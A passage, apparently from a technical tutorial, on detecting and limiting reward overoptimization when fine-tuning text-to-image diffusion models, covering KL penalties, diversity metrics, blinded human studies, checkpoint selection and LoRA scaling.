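| Run | Steps | GenEval | LAION score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 21.85 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
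| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 22.54 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 21.96 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 5.23 | 22.59 | 1.10 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

After 1,200 steps, the penalized run came close to the GenEval score that the unpenalized run had reached in 400, and its HPSv3 score was much higher. The small gap in GenEval seems unlikely to explain the large gap in HPSv3, so besides slowing training, the penalty probably changed the kind of model that training produced.

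The penalty didn't remove the need to stop early, however. Between steps 400 and 1,200, all four held-out reward scores fell, and PickScore dropped below the base model's. A trainer who kept the last checkpoint would have missed an earlier one that scored higher on all four.

Overoptimization can also depend on how a method limits each update. Flow-GRPO calculates the ratio of each sampled denoising step's probability under the current weights to its probability when the image was generated. Clipping is meant to stop an update from pushing this ratio too far from 1. *GRPO-Guard* traces overoptimization to a bias in the ratio. Updates that favour high-scoring images never reach the upper clipping limit, so clipping doesn't restrain them. With the paper's correction for this bias, clipping acts about equally often in both directions.

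On a text-rendering task, the researchers compared Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard, each with and without a KL penalty of 0.04. The penalty substantially slowed Flow-GRPO. GRPO-Guard improved faster and more steadily, and it still consistently outperformed Flow-GRPO when both had the penalty. The "gold score" they tracked during training on this task was PickScore, so the evidence for better quality again comes from a held-out reward model. In a separate test without the penalty, human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images per task and clearly favoured GRPO-Guard over the baseline for image quality. A model's distance from the base model therefore only partly determines its quality.

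### When the reference moves or the penalty adapts

The comparison with early stopping assumes that the penalty always pulls the model toward the original base model. In GARDO it doesn't, because the method replaces the reference with a copy of the current model whenever the measured KL exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 gradient steps if that comes first. Exceeding the threshold therefore resets the reference and lets the run continue. The logged KL measures only movement since the last reset, so it can stay tiny while the model drifts far from where it began.

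Suppose a run resets 20 times, each time at a KL of κ. KL behaves roughly like a squared distance, so if every stretch moves in the same direction, the distances add up to 20√κ and the total KL is about 400κ. A trainer who wants to limit overall divergence must also measure KL from the original base model.

Zhu and colleagues work out what a moving reference does to the objective. If training reaches the penalized optimum in every epoch and the next epoch uses that model as its reference, then after K epochs

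p_K(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(K · r(x)/γ).

This is the distribution that a single round with a penalty of γ/K would give. The image that the reward model overrated by 0.1 would be 2.7 times as likely as its equal after one epoch, and 148 times as likely after five. Real training moves more slowly because it doesn't reach the optimum in each epoch, and updating the reference in small steps slows it further. But a penalty toward a moving reference only limits how fast the model moves away from its starting point, not how far it eventually goes, so it can't replace early stopping.

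CRD therefore adds a second penalty that pulls the model toward the fixed, guided base model. The penalty's weight is proportional to the image's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With a coefficient of 0.1, an image that scores 0.3 gets a weight of 0.03, and one that scores 0.9 gets 0.09. The model is thus freer to change where its images score low than where they score high. Early stopping can't vary the constraint this way, because it uses one checkpoint for every prompt.

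GARDO chooses which images to penalize by ranking each batch separately on the training reward, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. At the start of training, it applies the KL penalty only to the 10% of images whose rank on the training reward most exceeds their average rank on the other two. The last row of the table above shows the combined effect of this selection, the resets and a diversity term. GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 400 steps, with all four held-out reward scores above the base model's. Of those four, PickScore and HPSv3 are the fairer tests, because GARDO already uses the LAION predictor and ImageReward to decide where to apply the penalty.

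Training with GARDO still requires choosing when to stop. With Flow-GRPO and a text-rendering reward, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the training score from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51, slightly below the base model's 9.70.

One CRD experiment supports watching the KL from the original model. When Zhu and colleagues updated the moving reference quickly, the reward rose faster, but the KL became highly unstable and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the text-rendering reward. They say that large, unstable KL usually accompanies severe reward hacking. A sudden jump in KL is therefore a good reason to inspect the images, but the experiment doesn't establish a value at which training should end.

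### Diversity as a second limit

KL is a poor detector of lost diversity. Suppose fine-tuning keeps only a fraction q of the base model's outputs for a prompt, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The KL between finished images is then log(1/q), so discarding 99% of the outputs, which people would notice, produces a KL of only 4.6 nats. A change that people might not notice can add more. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a 512 × 512 image with 16,384 values, and shifting each one by a twentieth of the standard deviation of the sampler's noise, at a single denoising step, adds about 20 nats to the path KL.

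Diversity therefore needs its own measurement. The trainer generates images from n starting noises for each of several prompts and chooses a distance between images. LPIPS, a common choice, compares the features that a vision network computes at each location in the two pictures. An embedding distance summarizes each picture as one vector and compares the vectors, which makes it less sensitive to where things appear. If x_{c,i} is the image for prompt c and starting noise i, two averages are useful:

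- diversity across seeds: the average distance between x_{c,i} and x_{c,j}, with the same prompt and different noise;
- diversity across prompts: the average distance between x_{c,i} and x_{c′,i}, with different prompts and the same noise.

They detect different failures.

| What the model produces | Across seeds | Across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed picture for each prompt | near zero | can stay high |
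| The same picture for every prompt and noise | near zero | near zero |
| Varied pictures that ignore the prompt | can stay high | near zero |
| One style and background for everything | falls | falls |

A reward model that takes the prompt as input makes the first failure more likely, and diversity across prompts could stay high throughout the run. With the LAION predictor, both averages should fall as the model collapses.

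He and colleagues measure diversity across seeds using embeddings from the vision network DINOv3. In the penalized DiffusionNFT run, diversity fell by more than a third by step 400, from 21.84 to 13.87. Three of the four held-out reward scores in the table (PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3) had risen by then, so a trainer watching only those scores would have missed the loss of diversity. The same thing happened in Passaro and colleagues' RAM run.

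Diversity was a much worse guide to the fall in held-out scores between steps 400 and 1,200, because it barely changed over that period. A diversity limit of 14 would have ended this run by step 400, while neither saved checkpoint would have triggered a limit of 13. A diversity limit can protect variety, but it can't show when individual images start to get worse.

Some of the base model's diversity comes from errors, so the trainer should not try to preserve all of it. When a prompt asks for four wolves, images with two, three or five wolves make the set more varied, but a better model would produce fewer of those images. Noise and visible defects can also raise measured diversity. A limit is easier to interpret as a share of the base model's diversity, but the right share depends on how people will use the generator. Someone who makes twenty images of a prompt and picks one needs more variety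 than someone who makes only one.

Developers can also try to prevent the loss of diversity during training. Clark and colleagues applied dropout to the aesthetic predictor, but this didn't work, and the reward still scored each image separately.

An objective that rewards variety has to compare images with each other. GARDO generates 24 images per prompt and measures each one's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. If an image scores above the group's average, GARDO multiplies its advantage (how strongly training favours it) by that distance. Limiting the multiplier to above-average images avoids rewarding bad images just for being different. Adding this term to Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95, above the base model's 21.84, with the same GenEval score of 0.95.

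DINOv3 supplied both the training distances and the diversity scores for that result, so the model may have learned variations that DINOv3 exaggerates, just as it can learn to exploit a reward model. A trainer who uses such a term should monitor diversity with a different network.

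## Inspecting images and running human comparisons

Held-out scores, divergence and diversity can all look acceptable while the images develop an obvious flaw. Clark and colleagues saw this when they added a reward term that favoured differences between the images in a batch. With a large weight on that term, diversity within the batch rose, but the images became overly stylized. Looking at samples catches such failures quickly, but it is easy to do badly. A small blinded study with human judges is the closest most trainers can get to a gold signal.

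### Choosing checkpoints by eye

Black and colleagues kept each method's last checkpoint before the images deteriorated, but they don't say what criteria they used to judge deterioration or how many images they inspected. Their rule is also meant to find the end of the stopping window, not the peak. In the hypothetical run from the opening section, someone following it might keep step 600 even though judges preferred step 400.

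Prabhudesai and colleagues report stopping their aesthetic runs at epoch 7 but don't explain how they chose that epoch. Their code's README, as copied on the *AlignProp* page of the software directory Ecosyste.ms, adds only that the run stops early to prevent overfitting and that users can change the number of epochs.

Zhang and colleagues object that early stopping in both DDPO and AlignProp relies on interactive inspection, which doesn't scale. This is plainly right for DDPO but only a reasonable guess for AlignProp, since neither its paper nor its README mentions looking at images.

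The objection matters more when there are more runs. Inspecting 48 images from each of ten checkpoints, at three seconds an image, takes 24 minutes, which is a short time to spend on a single run that someone intends to release. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods on three pairs of reward models, and inspecting all fifteen runs this way would take six hours. A large hyperparameter sweep would take even longer, and two people might well choose different checkpoints.

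### What degradation looks like

The signs below are listed roughly from early to late. The order is pieced together from separate runs with different rewards, so any one run may skip some signs or show them in a different order.

**Style, background and lighting can become uniform** while every individual picture still looks good, as with the AlignProp paintings and sunlit DDPO photographs that Zhang and colleagues compared. Black and colleagues also saw nearly all images become more cartoon-like under a reward for matching the prompt, even though cartoon style was not part of the reward. They suggest this happened because the pretraining data mostly show animals doing human activities as cartoons, or because LLaVA, the vision-language model behind the reward, recognizes simple cartoons more easily.

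Some of this uniformity may be welcome. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that people usually prefer standard viewpoints and centred subjects, so the trainer has to decide beforehand which style changes count as damage.

The model that Clark and colleagues trained on a mix of rewards sometimes added too much detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Yet it almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, which the base model did less than half the time. Someone who inspected only the raccoon images would have seen the improvement and missed the excess detail.

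**High-frequency texture and lost meaning.** Clark and colleagues also rewarded a model for images that JPEG compresses poorly. When they trained it too far, strong fine texture covered the pictures, and an octopus had more than eight arms. Black and colleagues pursued a similar goal with DDPO, and their model eventually produced noise with no recognizable content. These cases are extreme because the reward directly favors fine texture. But when Clark and colleagues rewarded CLIP similarity between image and prompt, image quality also declined after many steps, even though the CLIP score had improved.

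**The model produces one image for everything.** This is the final collapse described earlier. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' run with full backpropagation, it happened within two epochs, so saving one checkpoint per epoch would have left little chance of seeing earlier signs. This stage is easy to spot without a careful protocol, but by then the only useful response is to go back to a much earlier checkpoint.

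### Building the image grid

The most useful layout is a grid with a row for each combination of prompt and starting noise and a column for each checkpoint, including the base model. Black and colleagues lay out their figures this way. Because the prompt and noise stay fixed along a row, any difference between its images comes from the weights. Each prompt needs several rows with different noise, because you can't tell from one image per prompt whether the model has stopped varying its output.

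The prompts should give each kind of damage a chance to show. For a run trained on animal names, they might include these:

| Kind of prompt | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training theme | "shark" | shared style, lighting or background |
| Simple drawing | "a pencil outline of a cup" | unwanted detail |
| Subject with countable parts | "an octopus" | wrong anatomy |
| Specific colour or number | "a green colored rabbit", "four wolves in the park" | a model that ignores the prompt |
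| New subject and activity | "a duck taking an exam" | damage outside the training theme |
| Same subject in two media | "a photo of a barn", "an oil painting of a barn" | one style replacing the other |

The duck comes from Black and colleagues, who used it to test whether their model could handle an activity it wasn't trained on. The last row matters because Clark and colleagues found that reward models behave differently on photographs and paintings, and that HPSv2 generally encourages more colourful, less photorealistic images.

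Twelve prompts with four starting noises each give 48 images per checkpoint. The earlier schedule of ten checkpoints, plus the base model, then needs 528 images. If a flaw affects a fraction f of a checkpoint's images, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^48,

which is 91% when f is 5% and 62% when f is 2%. A viewer who finds no example can rule out, with 95% confidence, a flaw that affects more than about 6% of images. This calculation treats the images as independent. In practice flaws cluster by prompt (a model that gets one octopus wrong will probably get the next one wrong too), so for rare flaws it helps more to add prompts than to add noises.

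Training software often displays images, but not in a form that suits this job. Hugging Face's AlignProp trainer, for example, accepts a function that logs images during the run. The sample function in its documentation logs the current training images, so the prompts and noise can change each time. It also shrinks every image to 256 × 256 pixels, which can hide fine texture. The caption gives the image's reward, so viewers can see the score before they judge the image. Whoever is training the model should generate the grid separately, at full size and without scores.

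### Hiding the checkpoint order

Knowing the order of the columns can mislead a viewer. Someone who expects the images to improve and then decline can see a peak among checkpoints that differ only by chance. Neighbouring columns also look alike, so the viewer may accept each small change and miss a large one that builds up over the whole run, such as grass spreading into every background. After one column looks bad, the viewer may notice flaws in every later column but excuse them in earlier ones.

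Shuffling helps with all of these problems. A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Before looking at any fine-tuned images, write down the questions to answer. For each image: does it show what the prompt asks for, without detail the prompt rules out? Are the anatomy and the number of objects right? Is there grain or repeated texture at full size? For each set of four: do the images share a background, lighting or composition that the prompt doesn't require?
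2. Give the checkpoints random labels, and shuffle the columns again for each prompt. Include the base model under a random label too.
3. Include one checkpoint twice under different labels. The difference between its two results shows how consistent the viewer is.
4. Count the flawed images under each label, and only then reveal the order.
5. Look at the grid once more in training order to find where each flaw first appears.

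The counts should be compared with the base model's, because it makes mistakes too. They are also noisy. If 20% of the images from each of two models are flawed, each count out of 48 has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the difference between two independent counts has a standard deviation of about four. A checkpoint with four more flawed images than the base model may therefore be no worse. Eight more would be a reasonable limit, unless the extra flaws are all of one new kind.

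The final pass in training order helps the trainer find where a problem starts. If texture first appears at step 520, for example, the trainer can generate more images from the checkpoints just before it. But the trainer should use the blinded counts to choose which checkpoints to keep as candidates, because viewing the images in order brings back the biases that shuffling removed.

### How many human judgments are enough

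One person's grid can eliminate bad checkpoints, but it can't reliably separate two good ones. A pairwise study can. It shows people an image from the fine-tuned model and one from the base model, made from the same prompt, and asks which is better. If a fraction p of n independent judgments favour the fine-tuned model, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a preference rate of 60%, the margin of error is 9.6 percentage points with 100 judgments and 4.3 with 500. The smaller study gives a range of 50.4% to 69.6%, which barely excludes the 50% expected if training had no effect. The larger study gives a range of 55.7% to 64.3%.

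Judgments are independent only if they don't share images, prompts or judges to any great extent. Suppose five people judge each of 100 image pairs, and the correlation between two judgments of the same pair is 0.4. The effective number of judgments is then

500 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) ≈ 192,

and the margin grows from 4.3 points to 6.9. Five hundred pairs with one judgment each would cost the same in human time and give a more precise answer about the model, at the price of generating more images. Several judgments per pair are worthwhile when the trainer wants to know how much people disagree.

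### Comparing three candidates with the base model

Suppose the grid leaves three plausible checkpoints, one early, one in the middle and one late. The trainer takes 300 prompts that neither training nor the grid used, and the three checkpoints and the base model each make one image per prompt from the same starting noise. Judges compare each checkpoint with the base model on every prompt, which takes 900 judgments, or 30 people judging 30 pairs each. The software places the fine-tuned image on the left or right at random, so a habit of choosing the left image doesn't favour either model.

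With 300 judgments, the margin of error for a 60% preference is about 5.5 points. Making three comparisons increases the probability that at least one candidate wins by chance. Dividing the usual 5% error rate among them raises the standard-error multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39, so a candidate must be preferred in about 57% of judgments to count as better than the base model.

Once the first round has removed any candidate that doesn't beat the base model, the remaining candidates should be compared directly with each other on new prompts. In the hypothetical run, judges prefer step 400 to the base model 66% of the time and step 600 to the base model 58% of the time. With 300 judgments for each, that eight-point gap is only about two standard errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model introduced earlier, the same difference in quality means that people would choose step 400 over step 600 in about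 58% of direct comparisons. With 300 direct comparisons, half as many judgments as before, that result would be three standard errors above an even split. Adding this round brings the study to 1,200 judgments, or five hours of work at 15 seconds each.

Judges who are asked only which image they prefer may favor the same vivid, striking pictures that the reward model overrates. Asking separately about visible defects and how well each image matches the prompt makes this less likely, as does showing the images at full size. Judges also can't detect lost variety by comparing one image from each model. For perhaps 50 of the prompts, they could see four images from each model and say which set they would rather receive.

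A few control pairs are worth adding. Judges should pick the left and right images about equally often when both come from the base model, and almost all of them should reject an image from a collapsed checkpoint.

Even a good study gives only a limited gold signal, because it measures quality at three checkpoints, for one set of prompts and one group of judges. It can't identify the best checkpoint if that checkpoint wasn't included.

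### AlignProp's human study

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that people preferred AlignProp's images to the base model's, and the same study compared AlignProp with ReFL and DDPO. They collected 500 responses per task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants saw images from AlignProp and one baseline for the same prompt.

| AlignProp compared with | Preferred for quality | Preferred for matching the text |
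|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

If the responses are independent, the margin of error on the 79.2% figure is about 3.6 points, so AlignProp's advantage over the base model is far too large to be sampling noise. AlignProp beat DDPO by about as much as it beat the base model, so these results provide no evidence that DDPO's training on HPSv2 improved image quality.

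The study is of little help in deciding when to stop, because participants didn't compare checkpoints from the same run. Prabhudesai and colleagues also don't identify the checkpoint that they compared with the base model. They may have used the models from their reward tables, which were fine-tuned for 100 epochs. An earlier or later checkpoint might have beaten the base model more or less often.

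The study doesn't test the decision to stop the aesthetic runs at epoch 7 either, because those runs used a different reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues say their human evaluations showed that a random truncation depth K gave the most promising images, but the published results compare AlignProp only with the three baselines above. They also don't report how many different prompts they used, so a reader can't tell how many independent judgments the 500 responses represent.

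### Vision-language models as inspectors

A vision-language model can answer the questions on the inspection sheet for thousands of images, which would address much of Zhang and colleagues' objection about scale. Whether it can replace the human viewer depends on how often it agrees with people, especially about the damage that reward fine-tuning causes.

In the 2026 tests described earlier, ArtifactReward picked the clean image in 80% of Hong and colleagues' pairs, but HPSv3 matched people's general preferences on only 71% of the pairs in an outside collection.

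These tests don't compare checkpoints from a single training run. The judges' errors may be worse there, because training pushes the images toward whatever automated judges overrate. LLaVA, for example, accepted a written number in place of the right number of animals. But LLaVA dates from 2023, and the model behind ArtifactReward is small by current standards, so newer models may do much better. A trainer can check this by having the judge label the pairs that people have already judged.

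Those shared pairs also allow the trainer to combine the two sources. Let H be the share of n human judgments that favour the candidate, J_n the judge model's share on the same pairs, and J_N its share on a much larger set from the same distribution of prompts. With a weight w, the combined estimate is

H + w(J_N − J_n).

If the judge rates the candidate higher on the human-rated pairs than on the large set, those pairs probably happened to favour the candidate slightly, so the formula lowers the human figure. A consistent bias in the judge appears in both J_N and J_n and cancels out. Using J_N alone would leave that bias in place, however many images the judge rated.

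The saving depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If they agree on a fraction a of pairs, and both choose each model about half the time, the correlation between their choices is 2a − 1, which is also the best value of w. The number of human judgments needed for a given margin then falls by a fraction (2a − 1)².

| Agreement with people | Saving in human judgments | Needed to match 300 human judgments |
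|---|---|---|
| 71% | 18% | 247 |
| 80% | 36% | 192 |
| 90% | 64% | 108 |
| 95% | 81% | 57 |

The judge saves too little at 71% agreement to be worth much effort, but at 90% it makes the study nearly three times as efficient. Agreement varies between tasks, so a judge could be worth using for counting objects but not for assessing style.

A judge given both images in one request may favour the one that comes first, so the trainer should run each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the preferred image changes. Even a mediocre judge can sort the grid by flagging images with wrong counts, stray text or visible artifacts. A person can then look at the flagged images and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to find flaws that the judge misses.

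## Choosing the final checkpoint, and alternatives to stopping

At the end of a run, one checkpoint rarely scores best on every measurement. Choosing is easier if each measurement is used for a fixed purpose, such as ruling checkpoints out or ranking the rest. The trainer can also weaken a late checkpoint by scaling down its LoRA weights, or blend it with the base model while generating images. Either may work better than stopping earlier.

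### A worked selection

Every number in this example is invented. A trainer fine-tunes LoRA weights on HPSv2 and saves eight checkpoints, each at about 1.4 times the previous step number. ImageReward is the monitor, D is the squared noise-prediction difference used earlier, and the diversity score compares images across seeds. Judges also make 50 blinded comparisons between each checkpoint and the base model.

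| Training step | HPSv2 (training reward) | ImageReward (held out) | Divergence D | Diversity, % of base | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.270 | 0.15 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 100 | 0.281 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 97 | 54% |
| 140 | 0.285 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 95 | 60% |
| 200 | 0.291 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 91 | 66% |
| 280 | 0.298 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 86 | 58% |
| 390 | 0.306 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 78 | 62% |
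| 550 | 0.315 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 68 | 64% |
| 770 | 0.324 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 55 | 46% |
| 1,080 | 0.333 | 0.21 | 2.33 | 31 | 18% |

HPSv2 is highest at step 1,080, ImageReward at step 550 and the human win rate at step 200. Divergence is lowest and diversity highest at step 100, but only because that checkpoint has changed least from the starting model.

**The trainer discards checkpoints that breach a limit.** Before the run, the trainer set a maximum D of 1.0 and a minimum diversity of 70%, based on an earlier run whose images people had judged. Steps 770 and 1,080 breach both limits. Step 550 has the best ImageReward score, but the trainer discards it too because its diversity is two points below the minimum. ImageReward scores one image at a time, so a high score is not evidence that the lost variety didn't matter.

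**Shortlisting by held-out score.** Of the five remaining checkpoints, steps 390, 280 and 200 have the highest ImageReward scores. The difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard error of about 0.03, so steps 390 and 280 are nearly tied. Step 200 scores clearly lower but stays on the list because, if ImageReward shares the training reward's errors, its score peaks after the best checkpoint.

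The shortlist does not use the 50 judgments per checkpoint. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so step 200's eight-point lead over step 280 is little evidence that it is better. A sample this small can reveal a very bad checkpoint like step 1,080, but the limits had already removed that one, so the trainer could have skipped these 400 judgments.

**A blinded comparison can settle the choice of checkpoint.** On 300 new prompts, judges prefer step 200 to the base model 58% of the time, step 280 66% and step 390 63%. All three pass the 57% needed to show an improvement over the base model when testing three candidates. Step 200 is eliminated because it has the lowest rate, but steps 280 and 390 are too close to separate.

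The trainer therefore has judges compare those two checkpoints directly on another 300 prompts. Before the comparison, the trainer decides that a result between 44% and 56% counts as a tie and that the earlier checkpoint wins ties. Judges choose the image from step 280 in 171 comparisons (57%), so the trainer keeps step 280.

For the final report, the trainer generates images for 400 new prompts with new starting noise. Judges prefer step 280 to the base model 62% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. The trainer should publish this figure instead of the earlier 66%, because the trainer used the 66% in choosing step 280. The trainer also uses the new images to compute the final ImageReward and diversity figures, and a score from a reward model kept in reserve.

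The whole selection takes 2,000 judgments, or a little over eight hours at 15 seconds each.

### If the human study is unaffordable

Without judges, the trainer can still apply the limits and compare the remaining checkpoints by ImageReward. The highest score is at step 390. A more cautious rule is to take the earliest checkpoint within two standard errors of that score, which here means a score of at least 0.46 and selects step 280. This rule allows for ImageReward peaking late, and it usually preserves more diversity. It matches the judges' choice in this example, but in another run it could easily select a checkpoint that is too early.

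The trainer should also look at a shuffled grid of images from the base model and steps 200, 280 and 390. With 48 images from each, this takes about ten minutes and may reveal a flaw that ImageReward misses. In the final report, the trainer can then claim that held-out scores rose on fresh prompts, but not that people prefer the new model.

If the budget allows only 300 judgments, the trainer should use them to compare the chosen checkpoint with the base model. Choosing step 390 instead of step 280 would probably lose only a few points in this run. Releasing a model that people like less than the original would be a much worse mistake, and 300 judgments would usually be enough to detect a large drop.

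### DRaFT's test of early stopping

Clark and colleagues directly tested whether early stopping is the best way to limit overfitting to the reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV, using their large-run settings. They then measured how well the resulting models scored on PickScore, and compared three remedies:

- **Early stopping** used checkpoints from across the run instead of only the last one.
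- **LoRA scaling** took the trained model and multiplied its added weights by a constant below 1, which moves the model back toward the base model.
- **A KL penalty** added β‖ε_θ − ε_0‖² to the training loss, where β sets the penalty's strength and ε_θ and ε_0 are the two models' noise predictions. They computed it only at the last denoising step and trained a separate model for each value of β.

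LoRA scaling was more effective than early stopping or the KL penalty. The trainer can try many settings of LoRA scaling or early stopping after a single training run, while the KL penalty needs a new run for each setting.

The researchers also used LoRA scaling on their larger model. They trained it on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score, then multiplied its LoRA weights by 0.75 to reduce overfitting.

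This is useful evidence against assuming that an early checkpoint is always best, but it has serious limits. PickScore was a second proxy, and both it and HPSv2 started from OpenCLIP-H, so a remedy could score well on PickScore partly by preserving errors that the two share. The result is also a plotted curve from one base model and one training reward, without human judgments.

The learning-rate schedule may also have put early stopping at a disadvantage. In these 10,000-step runs, the learning rate was constant for 100 steps and then fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number. The first 1,000 steps therefore account for 28% of the sum of the learning rates over the run, and the first 2,500 for 47%. If checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps, even the first could already have been far from the base model. LoRA scaling can produce a model at any distance between the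 base model and that checkpoint.

### Later comparisons

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) came closest to a replication in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT-1, using PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. They compared KL penalties, LoRA scaling and a method of their own, but not early stopping.

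For each setting, they measured the training reward and how closely the diversity of the images matched the base model's. They measured diversity on 50 images for each of 40 prompts. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty on models trained with PickScore, but the KL penalty tended to do better on models trained with HPSv2.

The HPSv2 result seems to conflict with DRaFT's test, where LoRA scaling beat the KL penalty with the same training reward. But Clark and colleagues measured PickScore, while Jena and colleagues measured reward against diversity, and a method could preserve more variety and still produce images with lower PickScores. Neither study shows which remedy people would prefer.

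The KL penalty took more compute to tune. Jena and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths at 32 H100 GPU-hours each, or 256 GPU-hours for each combination of base model and reward. The best-looking strength was 0.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on PickScore and 10 for SDXL, so the best strength for one model was a poor guide to the other.

*Annealed Importance Guidance* (AIG), the method they introduced, changes how a trained model generates images. At denoising step t, it uses the weighted average

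γ(t)·ε_0 + (1 − γ(t))·ε_θ, with γ(t) = 1 − (1 − t/T)^p.

Generation starts at t = T with only the base model's prediction and ends at t = 0 with only the fine-tuned model's. With p = 2, the base model has 75% of the weight halfway through. Early denoising steps determine the broad composition and later ones fill in detail, so AIG takes variety from the base model and style from the fine-tuned model. LoRA scaling, by contrast, weakens the fine-tuning equally at every denoising step.

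AIG gave the best trade-off between reward and diversity on both models, with a smaller advantage when the reward was HPSv2. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people also found its images more diverse and of higher quality than those from unregularized DRaFT. But the participants didn't compare AIG with LoRA scaling, a KL penalty or an earlier checkpoint, any of which might also have beaten a fully trained DRaFT model.

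AIG needs predictions from both the base and fine-tuned models, so generating an image takes up to twice as many network calls. It also relies on the base model to set the composition, which is a problem if the fine-tuning was supposed to change it. Jena and colleagues found that AIG substantially improved image quality but did little to improve how well images matched their prompts.

A result from distilled models, which learn to copy a slower diffusion model in a few denoising steps, is less favourable to LoRA scaling. In *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) used DRaFT to fine-tune image generators that needed only two or eight steps. They tried a range of LoRA weighting coefficients, then kept the best one and added a penalty on the squared difference from the original model's predictions. Adding the penalty produced much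 better images than LoRA alone.

The penalized runs kept the best LoRA coefficient, so they show that the two remedies can work together, but not that the penalty would win by itself. The rewards, such as smoothness and similarity to the word "red", were also much simpler than human preference models.

A KL penalty can also delay the need to stop in policy-gradient training. *PRDP* (2024) introduced a fine-tuning method with a KL penalty and used it to train a model on the LAION score for 250 epochs, with 45 animal names as prompts. The model's images still matched their prompts, while DDPO without a penalty produced similar images for every prompt. But the two methods differ in more than the penalty, and an earlier DDPO checkpoint might have looked fine.

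### How a scaled-back late checkpoint differs from an early one

If W_0 is a layer's original weight matrix and BA is the matrix that LoRA adds, scaling by s changes the weights to

W_0 + s·BA, with s between 0 and 1.

The trainer should scale the product BA once, because multiplying both A and B by 0.75 would scale the product by about 0.56. The same idea works for a model without LoRA, by moving every weight part of the way back to its original value.

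Scaling down the LoRA update from a late checkpoint can give a different model from stopping early, because the path the weights take during training can bend. For example, style may improve first, then object counts, and then grain may start to appear. An early checkpoint has little of the grain but also little of the counting improvement, while a scaled-down late checkpoint keeps part of both. If the weights moved in a straight line, the model at step 200 would be identical to some scaled-down version of the model at step 1,000, and LoRA scaling would only offer finer control over how far the weights move from the base model.

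A simple approximation shows when this helps. Near the base model, the change in true quality at scale s is roughly

bs − ds²,

where b measures the benefit of the weight changes and d measures damage that grows faster as the changes get larger. The best scale is b/(2d), and it gives a gain of b²/(4d). Here are two invented checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | b | d | Gain at full strength | Best scale | Gain at best scale |
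|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Late | 12 | 14 | −2.00 | 0.43 | 2.57 |

Although the late checkpoint is worse than the base model at full strength, it is the best model in the table when scaled back. But if the later updates had mostly taught the model to exploit the reward, d would have risen much more than b, and the early checkpoint would have remained better.

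Jena and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for LoRA scaling to work. They assume that training has reached a minimum of its loss and that the loss is approximately quadratic around it. Under these assumptions, they show that a scaled model is the one training would have produced with an added penalty for moving the weights. A scale of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty coefficient of one third. However, an overoptimizing run often ends before reaching a minimum, with the reward still rising, and the base model may be too far away for the quadratic approximation to hold. The proof therefore makes LoRA scaling plausible but doesn't guarantee a good model at any particular scale.

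### Searching training step and scale together

A trainer can treat every combination of checkpoint and scale as a candidate. Trying another combination requires generating and scoring new images, but no further training. The limits on divergence and diversity still apply, and the trainer has to measure both again for each scaled model.

Reducing the scale s can make checkpoints that failed at full strength usable. For small changes, D is roughly proportional to s². In the worked example, step 390 has a D of 0.30 at full strength. Step 550 should reach about the same D at a scale of 0.71, and step 770 at a scale of 0.50. The trainer can generate images from these three models with the same prompts and noise, then compare ImageReward scores and diversity. Because all three are about equally far from the base model, any large difference probably comes from the direction in which training moved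 them.

If step 770 scaled by 0.50 does best, the trainer can try nearby scales such as 0.40 and 0.60. If step 390 does best, the later updates have probably added little value. This takes far fewer images than testing every scale at every checkpoint.

The larger search also makes a lucky score more likely. By the earlier formula, choosing among eight equally good checkpoints inflates the top score by about 1.42 standard errors, and testing four scales for each checkpoint raises that to about 2.07. The trainer should therefore measure the winning combination one final time on fresh images, and take only two or three combinations to human judges.

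Jacq and colleagues did a similar search over training step and reward strength. They trained models with several reward weights for 10,000 steps and evaluated each one every 2,500 steps. They kept the Pareto front, meaning the models that no other model beat on both reward and FID. They generated 50,000 images for each evaluation, so random error was much smaller than it would be with a few hundred.

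*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) also reports ImageReward and FID every 1,000 updates up to 5,000. A trainer can use plots like these to rule out checkpoints that are worse than another on both measures. The plots don't show how much worse an FID to accept for a higher reward, so the trainer still needs a limit on FID or human comparisons to choose among the rest.

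### Does stopping leave the cause in place?

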